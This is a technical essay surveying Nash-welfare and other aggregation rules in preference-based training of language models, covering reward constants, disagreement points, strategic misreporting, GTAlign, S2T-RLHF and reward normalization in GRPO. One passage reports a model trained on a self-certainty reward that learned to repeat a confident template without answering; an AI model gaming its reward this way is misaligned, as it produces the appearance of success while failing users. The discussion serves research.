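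A party can be one person or a group, as long as its preferences persist across prompts. Each comparison is labeled with its party, so the method does not need to sort users into groups as MaxMin-RLHF does.

Zhong and colleagues use an example with three answers to show why the labels matter. Half the population values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the pooled data, preferences between any two answers split evenly, so a single reward model gives all three the same score, and A or C may be chosen by chance. With separate rewards, Nash welfare selects B, which is worth 0.5 to everyone.

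### The welfare family

Let V_m(π) be party m's expected reward under policy π, and let M be the number of parties. Zhong and colleagues measure collective welfare by

W_α = ((1/M) Σ V_m^α)^(1/α) for α ≤ 1 and α ≠ 0,

W₀ = (V₁ × V₂ × … × V_M)^(1/M).

Bakker and colleagues used this family to rank statements. It gives the average at α = 1, Nash welfare at α = 0 and the minimum as α goes to −∞. (FairGrad's a corresponds to 1 − α.) If two parties have values of 4 and 1, the average is 2.5, Nash welfare is 2 and the minimum is 1.

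Nash welfare is the only member of this family whose choice always stays the same when one party's utility is multiplied by a positive constant. The average is the only member whose choice always stays the same when a constant is added to one party's utility.

### Learning the rewards and choosing a policy

Zhong and colleagues assume that party m's reward for answer a to prompt s is

R_m(s, a) = θ_m · φ(s, a) + C₀.

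Here φ(s, a) is a list of d numbers that describe the prompt and answer, such as a pretrained model's internal representation of them. The vector θ_m contains the party's weights on those features, and C₀ is a constant that the developer chooses. The parties' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The weights also share a low-dimensional structure, θ_m = U w_m, where the matrix U contains r directions common to all parties and w_m contains r numbers specific to party m. With 4,096 features and r = 5, only five numbers have to be estimated for each party once U is known.

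The method has three steps:

1. Fit U and every party's w_m together, by maximum likelihood on all the labelled comparisons.
2. Build a confidence set around each party's estimated weights, containing the weights that the data leave plausible. The set is wider in directions that the party's comparisons rarely tested.
3. Score each candidate policy by its Nash welfare under the least favorable weights in the confidence sets, and choose the policy with the highest score.

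For example, suppose policy X has an estimated value of 2.0 for both parties, with a margin of error of 0.2, and policy Y has estimated values of 2.5 and 2.2, with a margin of 0.8. Y has the higher product of estimated values, 5.5 to 4.0. But the lowest plausible values are 1.8 for both parties under X, and 1.7 and 1.4 under Y, so the cautious rule selects X, by 3.24 to 2.38. This keeps the method from choosing a policy just because sparse data inflated its estimated values.

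### The error bound

Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C* × √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Each party supplies n comparisons, and C* is larger when those comparisons poorly cover the kinds of answers the best policy would give. Quadrupling n halves the bound. The second term is the error from learning the shared directions, and it shrinks as M grows because all M parties' comparisons help to learn them.

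Learning each party's d weights separately would replace the first two terms with roughly d. Ignoring constants, sharing therefore improves the bound only if M is greater than about r² log d. With 4,096 features and five shared directions, the threshold is about 210 parties. The theory is more useful to a developer with hundreds of individual users than to one with two or three large groups.

The theorem also requires n to be much larger than d, so every party has to supply far more comparisons than there are features. This is hard for a small party, and sharing does not relax the requirement. The parties' preferences also have to vary enough to reveal all r directions.

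The same bound holds for the average and the minimum. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of welfare function mainly determines the social goal and barely affects how hard the rewards are to learn.

However, this equality depends on C₀. If no party's value is off by more than 0.01, neither the average nor the minimum can be off by more than that. Nash welfare can be off by much more when a value is near zero. Values of 4 and 0.01 have a Nash welfare of 0.2, and lowering the second value by 0.01 reduces the Nash welfare to zero, a loss 20 times the error. A large enough C₀ keeps every value well above zero and prevents such losses.

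### The constant that comparisons cannot reveal

To keep all rewards positive, Zhong and colleagues require C₀ to exceed BL, where B is the largest allowed length of θ_m and L is the largest length of φ(s, a). As with any Bradley-Terry reward, comparisons can't determine the right constant. Zhong and colleagues warn that different values of C₀ can lead to different welfare-maximizing policies, and that their guarantees hold only for the chosen value.

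A small change to their example shows the effect. Suppose B is worth 0.4 to each party, so party 1 values A, B and C at 1, 0.4 and 0, and party 2 values them at 0, 0.4 and 1. The policy has to give a single answer.

| C₀ | Product for A or C | Product for B | Nash welfare selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.81 | B |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.44 | Tie |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.96 | A or C |
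| 5 | 30.00 | 29.16 | A or C |

B wins if (C₀ + 0.4)² is greater than C₀(C₀ + 1), which simplifies to C₀ < 0.8. Raising C₀ above 0.8 therefore changes the result from a compromise to one party getting everything, even though both parties' comparisons stay the same. In the original example, where B is worth 0.5, B wins whatever C₀ is.

The positivity requirement can determine the outcome by itself. If the values in the example equal θ_m · φ, then BL is at least 1, C₀ must be greater than 1, and the method never selects B. A developer could instead shift the features so that each party's values run from −0.5 to 0.5. This would leave all differences between rewards unchanged, but C₀ could then be as low as just above 0.5. That is equivalent to adding a constant just above zero to the original values, so B could win. The outcome therefore also depends on where the features' zero point is set.

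A large constant turns Nash welfare into something close to the average. When C₀ is much larger than the differences between rewards,

Nash welfare ≈ C₀ + average − variance / (2C₀),

where the average and variance are those of the parties' values before adding C₀. The constant thus controls how much inequality counts. A developer who chooses Nash welfare for its fairness and then adds a large constant gets nearly the utilitarian rule.

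The constant also removes protection against rescaling, which Zhong and colleagues give as an advantage of Nash welfare. Suppose the policy answers A with probability p and C otherwise. With C₀ = 1, the product (1 + p)(2 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. If party 2's fitted reward differences double, perhaps because its annotators were more consistent, the product becomes (1 + p)(3 − 2p), which is largest at p = 0.25, so party 2 gets its favorite answer, C, 75% of the time. With C₀ = 0, p would stay at 0.5.

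Adding the same constant C₀ to every party's reward does not change which policy maximizes the average or minimum reward, but it can change which policy maximizes Nash welfare.

### The constant in the simulation

Zhong and colleagues' main simulation has 24 parties in three equal clusters, three prompts and nine possible answers. Only three of the 24 features matter to the parties. Each cluster has an answer that suits it best, and another answer is a compromise.

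Learning the rewards jointly instead of separately reduced the average estimation error from 0.622 to 0.399 with 150 comparisons per party, and from 0.225 to 0.119 with 3,000. The resulting policy also came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than policies based on separate or pooled estimates. The pooled policies remained well short of that optimum even with the most data, because no single reward can represent three clusters with different preferences. The policy chosen for Nash welfare also had a higher average and minimum than a pooled policy.

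The theory does not determine how wide the confidence sets should be, because the bound contains an unspecified constant. Zhong and colleagues set the width by hand and checked it against the true parameters, which a developer with real data would not know.

The simulation added a constant C₀ = 8.5 to the rewards, although anything above about 4.75 would have kept them positive. At 8.5, the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each cluster its favorite answer on one of the three prompts. The clusters' average rewards under this policy are 0.83, 0.75 and 0.58 before adding the constant. With any constant above about 18, a policy that gives the first cluster its favorite answer on two prompts would have higher Nash welfare. Its average rewards, also before adding the constant, are 2.08, −0.42 and 0.58. A constant of 8.5 is therefore reasonably safe in this simulation, but calculating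 the upper threshold requires the true rewards.

### Which fallback to subtract

Nash's original rule avoids the problem because subtracting a disagreement point cancels any constant added to a party's reward. It also restores the protection against rescaling. Zhong and colleagues describe this version in an appendix, but their main analysis uses C₀.

Someone then has to choose the fallback. The table shows three options for the example where B is worth 0.4. "None" means no single answer leaves both parties better off than the fallback.

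| Fallback | Its value to parties 1 and 2 | Best single answer | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party's least favorite answer | 0 and 0 | B | A 50%, C 50% |
| A model that gives all three answers equally often | 0.47 and 0.47 | None | A 50%, C 50% |
| A model that answers A 70%, B 20% and C 10% of the time | 0.78 and 0.18 | None | A 80%, C 20% |

Measuring each party's gain from its least favorite answer lets answers that nobody wants affect the result. Suppose the model could also give answer D, which is worth −1 to party 1 and 0 to party 2. Party 1's fallback drops to −1, so every other answer looks like a large gain for it, and the rule selects C, party 2's favorite. A language model can produce any number of bad answers, and a reward model's scores for them are probably unreliable.

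The reference model is easier to justify because it is what users would have without further training, and developers can estimate its reward for each party by sampling answers. But the bargain then preserves any advantage the reference model gives to one party. In the last row of the table, party 1 starts far ahead and both parties gain only 0.02.

A refusal to answer is another possible fallback. Annotators can compare refusals with ordinary answers, which puts both on the same reward scale. A party that minds refusals less would then get a better deal, because it has less to lose if bargaining fails. This may be fair if the party objects to the model discussing the subject at all, but less so if the party has other sources of information.

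*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) requires every objective to have the same average reward, C, under a known base policy. This removes arbitrary differences between the objectives' zero points but leaves a common constant. If C were 0, the base policy would be the disagreement point. But Xiong and Singh also assume that no reward is negative, so C must be positive unless the base policy always earns zero. In a product, C then plays the same role as C₀.

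Subtracting a fallback can also leave gains close to zero, where small errors in the estimated rewards greatly affect the product. The error bound would then need an extra condition, such as a minimum gain for every party under the best policy. Zhong and colleagues make a similar assumption when they extend their results to tasks with several steps, requiring every party's value under the best policy to exceed a fixed positive number.

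### Reaching a Nash target through weighted sums

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method is computationally heavy. Xiong and Singh add that the policy has to be retrained whenever the developer changes the welfare function. They reduce the problem to a series of weighted sums, which are much easier to handle. If a developer has already trained one model for each objective from the same reference model, the best policy for a weighted sum gives each answer a probability proportional to

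π₁(y)^(d₁) × π₂(y)^(d₂) × …,

where the weights dᵢ add up to 1. The developer can therefore combine the models' probabilities as they generate text, without further training.

To use this for a nonlinear rule, Xiong and Singh set a target level of welfare. They then repeatedly calculate each objective's average reward, find the nearest combination of rewards that meets the target, and use the direction to that point as the next weights. Suppose two objectives have rewards of 3 and 1, and the target is a Nash welfare of 2. The nearest point that meets the target is about (3.12, 1.28), so the rewards need to rise by about 0.12 and 0.28. The weights are then about 29% and 71%, with more weight on the objective with the lower reward.

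Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama-2-7B with α = 0.5, halfway between the average and Nash welfare. The table gives the distance from the target for harmlessness and helpfulness, so lower is better.

| Weights on harmlessness and helpfulness | Xiong and Singh's method | Fixed weighted sum | Averaging the models' parameters | Training on the combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.555 |
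| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 1.314 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 1.526 |

For harmlessness and humor, the advantage over a fixed weighted sum was much smaller. With equal weights, the distances were 0.720 and 0.723, and with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the fixed sum was slightly better.

The results in the last column are partly due to the missing zero. The combined reward is undefined for negative rewards, so Xiong and Singh replaced these with zero before training. They suggest that this version did badly because a reward that stays at zero gives the model nothing to learn from.

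The method maximizes welfare exactly only if the target is the highest level any policy can reach. If no policy can reach the target, the method minimizes a distance in reward units, so rescaling a reward can change the result. None of the policies in the table reached its target.

### Ranking policies instead of comparing rewards

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) measure how good a policy is for a party by the share of all possible policies that the party likes less. This avoids comparing rewards between parties. Adding a constant to a party's rewards or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the share unchanged.

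There are infinitely many policies, so Alamdari and colleagues use volume to measure the share of policies that a given policy beats. In the example with A, B and C, the possible lotteries form a triangle. B is better than 40% of them for each party, and an even lottery between A and C is better than 58%. Always answering A is better than all the others for party 1 and none of them for party 2. Their max-quantile rule maximizes the smallest share across parties, so it selects the even lottery. They prove that there is always a policy that beats at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies for every party.

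Alamdari and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time. The parties cared about different warehouses, and their rewards had different scales. To evaluate the policies, the researchers rescaled each party's reward to run from 0 under its worst policy to 1 under its best. With five parties who each cared about one warehouse, Nash welfare was 0.54 for the max-quantile rule, 0.22 for the egalitarian rule and 0.05 for the utilitarian rule. However, the egalitarian and utilitarian rules used the original rewards, so rescaling those rewards first might have closed much of the gap without any need for volumes.

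The approach would be hard to apply to a language model. Nearly all possible policies would write gibberish, so any sensible policy would beat almost all of the alternatives for every party, and the shares would barely differ between sensible policies.

Zhong and colleagues propose a different method that does not use rewards. They average the parties' preferences between each pair of answers and look for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average. This requires no constant and works even if a party's preferences are cyclic, but it gives no special priority to parties with low values. They show that it agrees with the utilitarian rule when there are two parties whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the example where B is worth 0.4, it never selects B.

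### Parties who misreport

Labelled parties have a reason to misstate their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that a party can gain by misreporting under both MaxMin-RLHF and Zhong and colleagues' method with the average as its objective.

In their example for the average, the first party values answers a and b at 0.5 and 0.75, and the second values them at 0.5 and 0. If both report honestly, the rule selects a, which totals 1.0 against 0.75 for b. But the first party can pretend to dislike the feature that the second party cares about, which lowers its reported value for a to 0. The totals become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, so the rule selects b. The first party gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

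In the worst case, one dishonest party can destroy nearly all the welfare the others could have had. It does this by exaggerating its preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, including itself, but is correlated with the answers it wants.

Kleine Buening and colleagues did not analyze the Nash product. With a disagreement point, a party cannot change the outcome by exaggerating all of its preferences by the same factor, but it can still gain by understating how much it likes a compromise. Suppose B is worth 0.7 to both parties, lotteries are allowed and the fallback is worth 0 to each. If both parties report honestly, the rule selects B. If party 1 claims that B is worth only 0.4, the rule selects A with probability 1/6 and B otherwise. Party 1's true value rises from 0.70 to 0.75, and party 2's falls to 0.58.

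Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k parties, any method that always makes honest reporting each party's best strategy can achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either follow one fixed party or always choose between the same two options.

They propose a partial solution that replaces the average of the parties' weights on each feature with the median. A party that exaggerates can't move the median past the next party's weight. Like Zhong and colleagues' method, this one also plans for the least favorable plausible rewards. Under additional assumptions, including that the policy can adjust each feature independently, the most a party can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

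The median fits poorly with the aims of Nash welfare because it ignores how strongly a minority feels. If three parties have a weight of 1 on some feature and two have a weight of −5, the median is 1 and the average is −1.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues guarantee that the policy approaches the highest average welfare as more parties join, but this relies on the median approaching the average, which may not happen when preferences are this lopsided.

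### Welfare lost by learning from comparisons

Honest comparisons can also lead to a poor choice, because they show which answer people prefer more clearly than how much they prefer it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss in welfare by a policy's distortion. Distortion is the best achievable average welfare divided by the policy's average welfare, in the worst case over all preferences that fit the comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that no welfare is lost.

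Suppose 60% of people value answer X at 0.1 and answer Y at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and Y at 1. If people nearly always choose the answer they like better, X wins about 60% of the comparisons, and pooled training selects it. The average value of X is 0.06 and that of Y is 0.40, so selecting X gives less than a sixth of the average welfare that Y would.

Halpern and colleagues summarize the general results on distortion for rewards between 0 and 1. The chance that a person prefers y to y′ is σ(η(r(y) − r(y′))), so a larger η means more consistent choices. As η grows, the distortion of standard RLHF without a KL penalty is at least about η and at most proportional to η². With one anonymous comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback, the competitive game between two policies, achieves this limit.

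The limit doesn't apply to Zhong and colleagues' method, because party labels and repeated comparisons let it estimate each party's reward differences. With enough data, it could find the policy with the highest average welfare if the Bradley-Terry model holds with the same amount of noise for everyone. But when a party is a group, the method still pools the members' comparisons. If the people in the example with X and Y all belonged to one party, that party's reward model would rank X above Y.

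## Language models rewarded for the product of two parties' welfare

The parties in Zhong and colleagues' method are people or groups of people. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, apply the product to a different pair, the user and the language model that answers. Their method, GTAlign, trains the model on the reward

W = √(U × L),

where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. Both are scores for a single response, so W is the response's Nash welfare.

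### The two welfare scores

Each welfare score is a weighted average of simpler scores.

| Component | Weight in U | Weight in L |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Length of the response | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Brevity of the reasoning | 0.3 | – |
| Correct format | – | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff matrix | – | 0.2 |

The definition of answer quality depends on the task. In mathematics, for example, it is whether the final answer is correct. U's length component favours responses of 100 to 1,000 tokens, and L's favours responses of 500 to 1,500.

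Before it answers, the model writes a payoff matrix for itself and the user as part of its reasoning. The matrix covers two kinds of question (vague or detailed) and three kinds of reply (a direct answer, a clarifying question, or an answer with a follow-up question). Zhu and colleagues say that the model then chooses the reply with the highest geometric mean of the two payoffs, but their published prompt tells it to maximize the sum, so the product enters through the training reward instead. The prompt also allows negative payoffs, and a reply with one for each party would have a positive product.

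### Why a zero for either side gives a zero total

Zhu and colleagues want a welfare function that treats the two sides alike, rises whenever one side gains and the other doesn't lose, and equals zero if either side's welfare is zero. The last condition is meant to stop training from ignoring one side. Among the welfare functions that range from the average to the minimum, this condition rules out the average and everything between the average and Nash welfare.

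The harmonic mean, 2UL/(U + L), fits these conditions as well as the product does. It treats both sides alike, rises with each score when both are positive, and falls to zero when either score does. Requiring scale invariance would single out the product, but Zhu and colleagues don't list it as a condition. Two of their conditions also conflict when one score is zero, because raising the other score should raise the total, but the total has to stay at zero.

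Zeros should be rare in practice, because U reaches zero only if the answer is worthless, its length is unsuitable and the reasoning is far too long. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem can still have an ideal length, brief reasoning, perfect format and a good payoff matrix. It would then get U = 0.5 and L = 0.6, so W would be 0.548, more than half the maximum. The plain average of U and L would be 0.55.

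The average of U and L exceeds their geometric mean by (√U − √L)²/2, which is tiny when the scores are close, and the quality component they share helps keep them close. The product still gives more weight to the lower score, because a small increase in U raises it L/U times as much as the same increase in L. At the average scores GTAlign reached on its four main tasks, this ratio was between 1.2 and 1.6, roughly equivalent to a weighted sum with 55% to 62% of the weight on the user.

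### Training and results

Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on examples from two larger models, keeping for each question, out of nine responses, the one with the highest W. They then trained it with PPO for 150 steps to make responses with a high W more likely. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, helped score each new response.

The tasks were hard mathematics problems, writing, ambiguous factual questions, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Three other models were rewarded for the user's welfare alone, the model's welfare alone, or the equally weighted sum of the two. The table shows results averaged over the four tasks.

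| Training reward | User's welfare | Model's welfare | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's welfare | 0.584 | 0.531 | 0.538 |
| Model's welfare | 0.414 | 0.782 | 0.552 |
| Sum | 0.482 | 0.752 | 0.591 |
| Product | 0.540 | 0.751 | 0.634 |

Training on the product gave the highest W and the best answers on all four tasks. In mathematics, for example, the model trained on the product got 50% of its answers right, compared with 42% for the model trained on the sum, and its outputs were less than half as long. Training on the product also gave the highest W on three datasets not used in training.

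The model trained on the product of user and model welfare achieved a higher sum of the two on all four tasks than the model trained on the sum itself. In mathematics, it also gave the user more welfare (0.417) than the model trained on the user's welfare alone (0.378). A difference in goals can't explain these results, so probably the competing models had not finished learning or chance played a part.

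Zhu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs for these comparisons, but their test of different component weights gives some indication of it. Some identical sets of weights appear twice under different labels, and their results differ by up to 2.9 percentage points, compared with a full range of only 6.9 points across the tested user weights. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the product with the harmonic mean, the minimum or a sum that gives the user more weight.

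Three people also rated responses to 20 questions from each task on a five-point scale. GTAlign averaged 4.15, compared with 3.73 for the model after fine-tuning on examples and 3.46 for the original model. The raters did not see responses from the model trained on the sum, so their ratings don't show that the product itself helped.

### Whether the model is a party

Each party in Nash's original bargaining problem can refuse to cooperate. Nash (2009) notes that players in practical game theory can be corporations or states, not only individuals. But each party needs preferences over the outcomes and a fallback if there is no agreement.

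The "model's welfare" in GTAlign meets neither requirement. Developers chose its components, and it doesn't measure anything the model wants or experiences. The largest component is answer quality, which the user wants. Another 40% of the score rewards the model for following the prescribed reasoning procedure. The model can't reject a bargain, and a score of zero is the bottom of the scale rather than the outcome without an agreement.

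The company that runs the model would be a more plausible party. It pays for computation and can withdraw the service, just as users can leave. Zhu and colleagues bring in the company's interests when they discuss pricing. Under a flat subscription, the company saves money on short outputs. If customers pay per token, the company earns more from long outputs, though customers prefer short ones. L suits a company that charges per token but not one that sells subscriptions, because it always favours longer responses than U does.

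Zhu and colleagues adapt a trained model to a new pricing policy by pausing it after it writes the payoff matrix, subtracting a token cost from one side's payoffs, and letting it continue. In their example, the model switches from a clarifying question to a direct answer. They acknowledge that a provider could use this technique to put profit ahead of users, but argue that the payoff matrix makes this visible and that the product of the two parties' welfare protects users. The product offers little protection at this stage if the model follows the prompt and maximizes the sum instead.

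A developer can still use the product to balance two objectives rather than two people, as Nash-MTL does with tasks, but the bargaining axioms then need a separate justification. For example, the symmetry axiom, which requires equal treatment, is clearly reasonable for two people with equal standing, but less clearly so for a user's interests and a score for correct formatting.

### Multiplying within responses or across them

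GTAlign multiplies the two parties' scores within each response and then averages the products. Zhong and colleagues average each party's reward first and then multiply the averages, which can favour the opposite behaviour.

Suppose half of a model's responses score (1, 0) and half score (0, 1). A second model always scores (0.4, 0.4), and a third always scores (0.1, 0.1).

| Model's behaviour | Geometric mean of the average scores | Average of each response's geometric mean |
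|---|---|---|
| Alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the two parties' average welfare favours taking turns, whereas multiplying their welfare within each response favours a compromise every time, even the one at (0.1, 0.1), which gives each party a fifth of what it would average by taking turns.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the first criterion scalarized expected returns and the second expected scalarized returns. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, illustrate them with a company that processes many videos a day and a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company cares about its average speed and power use, so it should average first. The patient experiences only one outcome, so the balance within that outcome matters. Both criteria matter in another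 of their examples, where workers handle toxic substances that can harm them through a single large dose or through gradual exposure.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two lopsided actions and a balanced one. Totals of (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4) are consistent with its figures. Mixing the lopsided actions equally gives averages of 5 and 5, with a product of 25, but each individual outcome has a product of 9. The balanced action has a product of 16 whether the product is taken before or after averaging. *AETDICE* also proposes a combined objective, which applies one function to each outcome, averages the results, and applies a second function to the averages.

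Averaging each party's welfare across responses before multiplying makes training harder. GTAlign multiplies within each response, which gives an ordinary reward that PPO can use directly. If the training objective is instead the product of the averages, the value of a response depends on the model's other responses. To first order, that value is U/Ū + L/L̄, where U and L are the two parties' welfare scores for the response and Ū and L̄ are the current averages, so the weights on U and L have to change as the model learns. When both averages are 0.5, a response that scores (1, 0) has a value of 2, and one that scores (0.4, 0.4) has a value of 1.6.

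With a weighted sum, there is no need to choose between averaging before and after adding, because both give the same result. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved a related theorem about whether to judge welfare before or after uncertainty is resolved. The theorem shows that only utilitarian rules satisfy both Pareto optimality and a linearity condition.

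The order affected GTAlign's results most on the mixture of harmful and harmless requests, where the product-trained model scored 0.714 on W and the sum-trained model scored 0.682. Taking the geometric mean of the reported average scores instead gives 0.716 and 0.706, so about two thirds of the product-trained model's lead came from better balance within individual responses. On the other three tasks, the order made almost no difference to the comparison.

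*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that extra rewards that guide learning can distort the true objective once they pass through a nonlinear function, and suggests treating them as a separate objective. GTAlign's format score has a similar role, but it is part of L, so the benefit of correct formatting depends on how well the response serves the user.

### Sentences as parties in S2T-RLHF

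A method can also use Nash's rule with only one objective. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for credit assignment, which means deciding which parts of a response deserve credit for its reward. Standard RLHF gives a whole response one score, so good and bad sentences in the same response receive much the same feedback. *S2T-RLHF* treats the sentences as the parties and divides the response's single reward among them.

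The method works in three steps:

1. Delete one word at a time from each sentence, up to three times, and record how the reward and the sentence's numerical representation change. From these changes, estimate an influence vector vᵢ for each sentence.
2. Solve VᵀVβ = 1/β, where the columns of V are the influence vectors. This is Nash-MTL's equation with influence vectors in place of gradients. Sentence i's utility is uᵢ = (VᵀVβ)ᵢ, and its share of the reward is uᵢ divided by the sum of all the utilities.
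3. Use a small neural network to divide each sentence's share among its tokens, with limits on how far a token's feedback can depart from the feedback for the whole response.

Chen and colleagues write that they chose Nash bargaining because it is scale invariant, symmetric and smooth, rather than for its game-theoretic meaning. They add that other rules with these properties could replace it. However, the final shares are not scale invariant across sentences. If two influence vectors are perpendicular, each sentence's utility is the length of its vector. With lengths of 2 and 1, the sentences get two thirds and one third of the reward, but doubling the second length makes the shares equal.

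Giving more credit to more influential sentences may be sensible, but influence can be harmful. In the perpendicular case, reversing a sentence's effect on the reward leaves its share unchanged, so a sentence that lowers the score can get as much credit as one that raises it. If the sentences were instead treated as players bargaining directly over a positive reward, with each sentence's utility equal to its share, Nash's rule would divide the reward equally.

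Chen and colleagues tested equal division in an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method. They trained Gemma-2-9B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and measured stability mainly by how much the PPO objective changed from one logged step to the next. The stability figures match those they report for the first 1,000 steps.

| Division among sentences | Average change in objective | KL divergence from the reference model | Wins and losses against standard RLHF |
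|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.0062 | 0.0046 | 51.4% and 38.8% |
| By sentence length | 0.0023 | 0.0044 | 51.1% and 41.3% |
| Nash | 0.0010 | 0.0042 | 53.3% and 38.3% |

The Nash version had the smoothest objective, but the evidence is weak. The reported spreads, 0.023 for equal division and 0.013 for Nash, are both larger than the difference between the two averages. The preference results are also close, and Chen and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

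The advantage also shrank later in training. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, the average change in the objective was 0.0072 with S2T-RLHF, 0.0095 with equal division among sentences, and 0.0111 with standard RLHF. But S2T-RLHF was less stable by other measures. By then, it had moved about 60% further from the reference model than standard RLHF had, and its reward scores varied almost twice as much.

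A stress test with a high learning rate provides stronger evidence against dividing the reward too finely. The rewards for two methods that assign credit directly to tokens fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while S2T-RLHF avoided this collapse. But Chen and colleagues show only an illustrative run, and it doesn't compare Nash's rule with other ways of dividing the reward among sentences.

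S2T-RLHF took 21.2 seconds per training step, compared with 11.7 for standard RLHF. Estimating the sentences' influence took 8.8 seconds, and solving the bargaining equation took 0.12 seconds.

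## Reward signals of different scales in one training run

GTAlign's two welfare scores both run from 0 to 1, so neither can dominate through scale alone. Developers often combine rewards with different ranges, such as a quality grade out of 10 and a check that gives 1 for correct formatting and 0 otherwise. How much each reward counts then depends on when the training algorithm puts them on a common scale.

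Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and grades them against one another. With several rewards, the standard version adds up each response's rewards and then normalizes the total:

advantage = (total − mean total) / standard deviation of the totals.

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages at a similar size on every prompt. But it doesn't balance the rewards, because it happens after they are added together, when the one with the widest spread has already determined most of the total.

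Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize before adding. For each reward j, their method calculates

Z_j = (R_j − μ_j) / σ_j,

where μ_j and σ_j are that reward's mean and standard deviation within the group. The advantage is the average of the Z_j.

Suppose a model gives four responses to a prompt. The table shows their advantages when the quality grade runs from 0 to 10 and when the same grade runs from 0 to 1.

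| Response | Quality (out of 10) | Format | GRPO, quality out of 10 | GRPO, quality out of 1 | GDPO, either scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 1.15 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.40 | 0.82 |
| C | 3 | 0 | −0.82 | −1.40 | −0.82 |
| D | 1 | 1 | −1.15 | 0.20 | −0.13 |

Rescaling one reward by a factor of ten changes GRPO's advantage for A from strongly positive to slightly negative. GDPO gives the same advantages at either scale. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the advantages under either method, since both subtract a mean.

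GDPO still adds the normalized rewards, so it is the utilitarian rule with each reward measured in units of its own spread. It shares Nash-MTL's scale invariance but does not account for whether the objectives conflict.

### What happens when one reward dominates

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured the effect of the order directly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. One reward was the share of sampled responses that reached the same final answer, plus a small bonus for putting the answer in a box. The other was self-certainty, which is high when the model strongly favours particular next words.

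When the rewards were added before normalization, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from answer agreement throughout training. When each reward was normalized separately before the addition, the two gradients were of similar size. These gradients are with respect to the tokens' log-probabilities, not the model's parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 69.4% with the first method and 73.0% with the second. By step 280, it had fallen to 46.5% and 67.2%, respectively.

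The damage probably depends on which reward dominates. Self-certainty is easy to exploit. A model trained on it alone ended up repeating a confident template without ever answering, and its accuracy fell to zero. Adding the raw rewards might have done less harm if the more reliable reward had had the wider spread.

Equal scales alone didn't make training stable either. Both versions in this comparison included a penalty on the small fraction of tokens that contribute most to the model's overconfidence. Without the penalty, the score of the version with separate normalization dropped from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260. A 3-billion-parameter model trained the same way still scored 80.4% at step 340.

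Small changes to a scale can matter even when every reward supposedly runs from 0 to 1. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model to write programs that choose the best combination of items under strict constraints. The total reward weighted format at 10%, whether the code ran properly at 20%, and solution quality at 70%. To put quality on a scale from 0 to 1, they divided the solution's score by an estimate of the highest possible score.

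An ablation changed only that estimate. The original multiplied the average value of a helpful pair of items by the number of pairs that could count. The replacement added up the values of the most valuable pairs instead, so it was always at least as large as the original. The share of problems with a valid solution fell from 97.8% to 70.4%.

The three training runs behind that average scored 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%. One run was unaffected, so three runs are too few to estimate the typical loss, but they show that a seemingly minor choice of divisor can determine whether a run succeeds.

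A larger divisor shrinks the quality reward relative to the other two. It also narrows the gap between valid and invalid solutions, because invalid ones get zero for quality. This is consistent with most of the failures being broken constraints. But the divisor also affects how many good solutions reach the cap of 1, so the ablation doesn't isolate relative scale. Nor does it directly test GDPO, since neither version normalized the three rewards separately.

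### What separate normalization does to a developer's weights

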